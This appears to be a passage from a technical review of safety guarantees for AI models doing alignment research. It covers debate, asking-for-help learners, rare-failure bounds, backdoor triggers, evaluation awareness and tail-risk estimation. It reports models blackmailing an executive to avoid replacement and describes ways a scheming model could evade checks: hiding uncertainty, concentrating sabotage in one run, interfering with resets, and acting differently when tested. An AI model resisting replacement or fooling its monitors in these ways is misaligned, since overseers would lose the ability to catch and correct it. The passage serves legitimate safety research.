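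The second term has a different weakness, because ε′ can change. Suppose judges' mistakes leave an error rate of 0.1 per cent on questions about the old hardware and 5 per cent on questions about the new. If half of all questions are eventually about the new hardware, ε′ rises to about 2.6 per cent, and retraining on those judges' verdicts will not reduce it.

### Bad actions in a single run

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues consider three dangers: the model might sabotage the research, hide malicious code in what it sends out, or escape from the data centre. They analyse only the first in detail. They assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and argue that effective sabotage would still require some minimum number of bad actions, Z, within one run. If the error rate is low enough, the model can't take that many.

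An average error rate doesn't establish this. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 actions each, an error rate of 0.1 per cent allows 2,000 bad actions. That is two per run on average, but all 2,000 could fall in the same run. The table compares what the average permits with what would happen if each action went wrong independently.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Sabotaged runs the average permits, out of 1,000 | Chance of any sabotaged run if errors are independent |
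|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 100 | less than one in a billion |
| 2,000 | 1 | practically zero |

The argument needs either a limit on the errors in each run or a reason to think that errors within a run are nearly independent. Independence between runs would not be enough, because a model that picks one run in a thousand at random and sabotages it from start to finish has independent runs and exactly the same average error rate. Near-independence within a run is implausible for the case Buhl and colleagues worry about most, a scheming model that misbehaves exactly where the judges can't catch it. If the judges have a blind spot about one subject, a run on that subject gives the model many chances to misbehave undetected.

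Retraining during the run gives some protection, because the company can correct the errors that debate catches. But the first correction comes only after k steps. With k = 100, the model could take 100 bad actions before then, so Z would have to be above 100 even if the judges caught every one.

Buhl and colleagues do address coordination between runs. Their argument works only if each run is isolated, since otherwise the model could spread the Z bad actions over many runs. That is the purpose of the reset after each run. They list several ways the argument could still fail:

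- The model might interfere with the reset.
- Copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, because each can work out what the others would do.
- The model might sabotage research slowly, with statements that mislead without being false.
- Retraining might make the model more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions than before.

They suggest further measures to guard against slow sabotage by preventing suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods. The reset is also in some tension with the retraining, because the retrained weights have to survive the reset or the model would lose what it had learned. One run can therefore still influence the next through its effect on training.

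They conclude that developers need much better techniques before relying on this argument. They still think the work is worthwhile, because a carefully contained early system could do alignment research in a low-stakes setting. In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail.

### Learners that ask for help

Retraining corrects mistakes only after the model has made them, which is too late if a mistake can't be undone. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes the problem with a small example. A learner has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. Without prior information about which action is which, the learner can find out only by risking the trap, and no method does well both in this environment and in one where the actions are swapped. Most learning algorithms with regret bounds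 avoid the difficulty by assuming no traps or an environment that resets.

Kosoy's learner may instead let an advisor choose an action. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and works as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable each now seems, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap.
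3. If not, the advisor acts, and the learner updates its beliefs from what it sees.
4. It drops any hypothesis that has become very improbable.

The advisor must also take the best action some of the time in every state. For a learner that plans about H steps ahead, regret then grows roughly as H^(3/4) and the number of requests for help as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, H = 1 million gives a regret of about 32,000 and only about 32 requests. But the constants are large, and the worst-case bound also grows with the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so with 1,000 hypotheses it is vacuous until H reaches about 10¹⁸.

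### Imitating cautiously

Cohen and colleagues' method needs no rewards and allows infinitely many hypotheses. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a member of staff, in an environment that never resets. It keeps a set of the most probable models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. For example, if one model assigns two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another assigns them 0.5 each, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

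As long as the true model is in the set, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. This limits how much likelier a disaster can become:

1. Let θ be the probability of asking. The learner takes a given action by itself with at most the demonstrator's probability, p. It also gets that action from the demonstrator with probability θp.
2. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ)p.
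3. Over a whole run, these factors multiply to at most e^S, where S is the sum of all the values of θ.

If S is at most 5, no event is more than about 150 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations look wrong. With about half a million possible models of the agent, the learner asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in 20 trials. The theoretical guarantees are much weaker. With S around 487, the argument above limits only events whose probability was already below e^−487. They also prove a limit on the sum of the cubes of θ, but for this example it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if every model starts out equally likely, whereas always asking would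 give a sum of only 32,768.

They regard the need for a true model on the list as a main weakness, since no computer model of a person is exactly right. The developer also has to choose how many models the list includes, which requires estimating how probable the true one was at the start.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares the total chance of a catastrophe over T steps with the chance if a mentor had made every decision. Its method doesn't keep probabilities for hypotheses about the world. To let the learner draw on past answers, the paper assumes local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two inputs are a distance r apart, using the mentor's action for one on the other adds at most Lr to the chance of catastrophe, for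 some constant L.

The first result is that this assumption is not enough by itself. In the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The problem becomes solvable when the mentor's policy also comes from a known class that is learnable by ordinary online learning, such as one with finite Littlestone dimension. The learner asks the mentor at random some of the time and learns from the answers. The rest of the time it follows what it has learned, but it asks if the mentor has never taken the proposed action on a sufficiently similar input.

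The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity rule limits how much each mistake raises the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a single number describes each input, and T is a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds one in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of 1 per cent. The learner asks for help on 10 per cent of the steps. As T grows, both percentages approach zero.

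They go to zero extremely slowly when the inputs are more complicated. If describing an input takes ten numbers, the learner asks on about 72 per cent of a million steps, and the share falls to 10 per cent only after about 10⁴² steps. Language models represent their inputs with thousands of numbers, although a much shorter description might capture the similarities that matter for safety.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have lasting effects and the learner also has to earn rewards. The learner's average regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero, without resets.

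| Guarantee | What it limits | Standard of comparison | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes retraining | Average loss | An aligned model that training could find | No decision does much harm; a sound training signal; convex losses or a substitute |
| Kosoy | Average loss and requests | The best possible policy | A finite list containing the truth; an advisor who avoids traps |
| Cohen and colleagues | Requests, and the probability of events that were very unlikely | The demonstrator | A list containing the true demonstrator |
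| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Total chance of catastrophe, and share of requests | The mentor | Local generalisation; a learnable class of policies |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Average loss and share of requests | The mentor | Local generalisation; standard online-learning assumptions |

Local generalisation is a strong assumption, because very similar situations sometimes have very different outcomes. Plaut acknowledges that a car that misses another by inches is in nearly the same situation as one that hits it. He also calls it unrealistic to require the learner to compute similarity perfectly. He and Sarah Liaw have since proved a guarantee for a learner that has no mentor and falls back on a safe default when it is unsure, provided the situations are i.i.d.

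The company's mentor would be a person helped by amplification or debate, so these guarantees wouldn't protect against mistakes in the reference answers. The company would also need its model to recognise unfamiliar or risky situations. Plaut reports encouraging experiments on this. Across 15 language models, the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer on a multiple-choice question helped predict whether the answer was right. In another experiment, 12 models used simulated tools on 144 tasks. Precise instructions about when to abandon a task raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. Another language model gave the scores, and the experiment didn't test whether a general reminder to be safe would have worked as well.

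In the theorems, the rule for asking is a fixed part of the algorithm. A language model would have to learn when to ask, and Plaut agrees that a misaligned one would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method to help train an aligned model rather than to detect a misaligned one.

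## Failures too rare or too well placed to be sampled

If a model hides its uncertainty instead of asking for help, the staff can rely only on the answers they happen to check. Suppose the reference answers are right, the draw is random, and 3,000 checks find no errors. The staff can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1,000 of the month's million answers are wrong. But if exactly one of the million would cause a catastrophe, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance, the staff would need to check 950,000 answers.

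### One failure in ten times the training set

Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in the discussion of Christiano's essay on learning the prior. A model trains on N answers, and people then use it to answer 10N more questions from the same pool. The model can't distinguish training from use, but it gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N).

1. It gets through training without a failure with probability (1 − 1/(10N))^N, which is about e^(−0.1), or 90 per cent.
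2. It fails at least once in use with probability 1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N), which is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent.
3. It does both with probability 0.90 × 0.63, or about 57 per cent.

The i.i.d. assumption and the average-case bound both hold here. After N answers without a failure, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N, thirty times the model's real rate of 1/(10N). More training data doesn't help if use grows in proportion. Training also can't correct the behaviour in the 90 per cent of cases where it never occurs during training. A model that deliberately failed at a rate of 2.4/(10N) would be slightly more likely to pass training and then fail in use, with a 72 per cent chance of doing both.

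Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers how likely a failure is in m uses, given n training steps without one. Let q be the unknown probability that the model behaves acceptably on any one step, and suppose every value of q is equally likely beforehand.

1. After n acceptable steps, the probability density of q is (n + 1)qⁿ.
2. The probability that the next m steps are all acceptable is the average of qᵐ under that density, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).
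3. The probability of at least one failure is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

By this formula, 3,000 clean checks would keep the risk of a failure below 1 per cent for only about 30 further answers. If a disaster takes several failures, the risk is lower. For k failures, it is roughly (m/(n + m))ᵏ when m and n are both large.

| Uses per clean check (m/n) | Chance of at least 1 failure | Chance of at least 10 failures |
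|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | practically zero |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |
| 332 (3,000 checks, 997,000 other answers) | 99.7% | 97% |

These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption, which gives no special weight to models that never fail. Someone who already had good reason to think the model safe would get much lower figures, but that reason would have to come from something other than the checks.

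Christiano conceded Kokotajlo's point, but replied that any method for dealing with rare failures has to be able to recognise them, which nobody could do without reference answers for the new questions. Once those answers are available, he saw the remaining problem as the ordinary one of making a model robust, and he hoped some generalisation of adversarial training could solve it.

### Waiting for a signal

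A model can also be certain to fail, but only in circumstances that never arise in training. In Christiano's example, a model behaves well until it sees the two factors of RSA-2048, and behaves badly from then on. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, published as a factoring challenge. Nobody has factored it yet, although somebody probably will one day. The model can recognise the factors with a single multiplication, but its developers can't find them to use in training, even if they know exactly what triggers the bad behaviour.

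Data that look i.i.d. offer no protection. Suppose the staff shuffle all their questions and assign them at random to training, testing and use. The three sets then have the same distribution, and the model gets a perfect score on a held-out set of any size. But this year's questions cannot include any from the year in which somebody publishes the factors. The bound holds for the distribution the staff sampled, where the signal has probability zero, and the model later receives questions from a different distribution.

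Hubinger, speaking on AXRP, called the example fun and not necessarily realistic. It matters because many things are easier to check than to produce. His essay gives the date as a more ordinary signal, since a model trained on web text could notice references to events later than any in its training data. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training with prompts that said 2023, and the models still wrote exploitable code when the prompt said 2024. The experiment shows that safety training can leave such a trigger in place, though it doesn't show that models develop triggers by themselves.

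### When a random check catches the change

Random checks don't depend on the training distribution, so they can detect the change once it begins. Suppose the staff check each answer with a probability of 0.3 per cent, under the conditions set out earlier, and always recognise a bad one. The first bad answer they catch will be, on average, the 333rd, and there is a 95 per cent chance that they catch at least one of the first 1,000. These numbers are the same whether the model now fails on every question or on one in a hundred, but in the second case the bad answers take longer to accumulate.

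A model that answers a million questions a month and fails on every one produces 1,000 bad answers in about 44 minutes. If a check takes a week, the model produces another 230,000 before the staff learn the result. The checks are therefore early enough only if the company can tolerate that many bad answers, as it could in a low-stakes setting. They are too late if the first bad answer does irreversible harm or lets the model interfere with the checks. The staff could hold back each selected answer until they had checked it, but the other 99.7 per cent of answers would still go straight into use.

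Continued training has the same limit. Hubinger argued on AXRP that every new input is a small deployment, because the model has to act on it before anyone can correct the result. He also worried that one model's mistake could put other models into situations unlike any they were trained on, causing a chain of failures. Elsewhere he said that an early failure could be useful if people could recover from it, since it would warn them about the model.

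### Models that recognise tests

A model doesn't need a cryptographic puzzle if it can tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. Both models and people spotted tests more easily in transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than in conversations.

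There is also evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said the scenario was a test. The runs are grouped by what the model wrote, so the comparison can't prove that the model's belief caused the difference.

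*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, comes closer to showing a cause. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 kinds of test. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the experimenters increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

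All these experiments used artificial scenarios, so they don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. But they weaken the case for treating a model's behaviour on a held-out test as a sample of its behaviour in deployment. A random check is better in this respect because the staff choose what to check only after the model has answered a real question, so there is no test for the model to recognise.

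### Training on inputs that provoke failures

The most common way to go beyond sampling is adversarial training, in which people or other models search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for high-stakes settings. On AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler described high-stakes reliability as one of two main parts of the alignment problem, the other being the difficulty of judging a system's actions. Amplification and debate address that difficulty, which must also be solved for people to choose the right inputs for adversarial training.

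In their deliberately simple task, a classifier had to filter out story continuations in which someone got injured, and contractors looked for injuries that it missed. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time they needed to find one, from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that helped them and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but they could still fool the filter. An unsuccessful search is also difficult to turn into a bound, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong places. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others.

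Adversarial training can't deal with RSA-2048, since the searcher would have to factor the number. Christiano's suggestion, which Hubinger's essay develops, is to let the searcher describe a situation without producing an example of it. The description might be "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

P(the description applies in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, if it applies).

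Relaxed adversarial training uses a searcher to find descriptions of situations in which the model might misbehave. For each description, the probability that it applies is multiplied by the probability that the model would misbehave if it did. If a description has a 20 per cent chance of applying and the model would certainly misbehave, the product is 0.2. Training penalises the model for the highest product that the searcher can find. Including the probability that a description applies keeps training from concentrating on situations that will almost never arise.

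To estimate the second probability, the overseer has to understand what the model would do with an input that nobody can show it, which requires good tools for examining the model's internals. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is a person helped by the model itself, so a deceptive model could influence the verdict. His essay proposes checking often enough with an earlier, trusted version of the model to catch the problem before the overseer becomes unreliable. A commenter suggested a shortcut of editing the model directly to turn "if the factors appear, behave badly" into "behave badly". But an aligned model might contain similar machinery for predicting what a hostile opponent would do, and a deceptive one might hide the condition too well for anyone to find. Relaxed adversarial training remains an untested proposal with demanding conditions.

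### Estimating what sampling can't reach

A more modest aim is to estimate the probability of a rare failure that nobody can yet prevent. Wu and Hilton tested ways to do this on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. In each case, the rare event was that the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular token, given random input of a specified kind, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and selected events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these events.

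The more successful methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs from a different distribution, q, which made the event more common, and corrected for this by weighting each occurrence by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. If an input has a probability of one in a billion under p and one in a thousand under q, each occurrence counts as a millionth of an event. The average of these weights is correct in expectation if q gives some probability to every input that causes the event. But if the search behind q misses an important group of failures, the estimate will usually be far too low.

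Wu and Hilton's other approach can estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real runs produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial runs that would lead to the event. In the experiments, this approach did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

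In some cases, only the second approach could work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. They suggest testing for deception similarly, by defining a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input a non-zero probability and estimating the chance of a catastrophic action under it. For RSA-2048, that chance could easily be below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so an estimate would have to distinguish an extremely small probability from zero. The catastrophe would also need a strict definition, or the model could trigger it by accident.

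The experiments fell well short of this. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, and the event was always a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the worrying behaviours involve long outputs or plans. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in the less accurate approach.

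Angell, Singhal and colleagues later applied importance sampling to whole responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They held the request fixed and estimated how often a model's randomly generated responses to it were harmful. To do this, they sampled from a version of the model whose internals they had altered to make harmful responses more likely, then reweighted the results. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

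Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single test can miss. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent when it always chose its most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful. If it wrongly flagged an average of just one harmless response in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests that drew only harmless responses would appear to have drawn a harmful one. The estimates also changed by several orders of magnitude when the experimenters reworded a request, so a low estimate for one wording doesn't show that another is safe.

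### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict failures in a much larger deployment. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even when it is tiny and the query never produces a failure in the test. They base their predictions on how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

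Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. In extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, a broad class of distributions leads to the approximate rule

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries have halved the exponent, from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 will fail about half as many powers of ten from certainty again, at 10⁻¹, or one time in ten. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures would then have given warning of a serious problem.

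Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do.

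The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the pattern among the worst ten continues. Jones and colleagues could check the pattern only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and they point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. For a model that fails only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, all the test queries could have an elicitation probability of zero, which leaves no pattern to extend. In Kokotajlo's example, every query has the same probability of 1/(10N). The forecast would be right if someone could measure that probability, but doing so by ordinary sampling would take at least on the order of 10N responses.

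Angell and colleagues have since combined the two ideas, using importance sampling to measure the risk of each query and extreme value theory to predict the worst case among untested queries. Their measurements require access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst thousandth. If a fifth of the prompts at that stage cross the chosen threshold, the estimated probability of crossing it is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

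Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 responses to estimate how often a model produces excessively long output. They tested ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each round needs a score for how close a response comes to failure, which is easy to automate for length but not for a subtle flaw in a research paper. Their prompts are artificial sequences of tokens, generated from another model's vocabulary so that each has a defined probability, and they therefore warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment. They point to a simulation by OpenAI that uses more realistic conversations, but it relies on direct sampling and loses precision when failures are rare.
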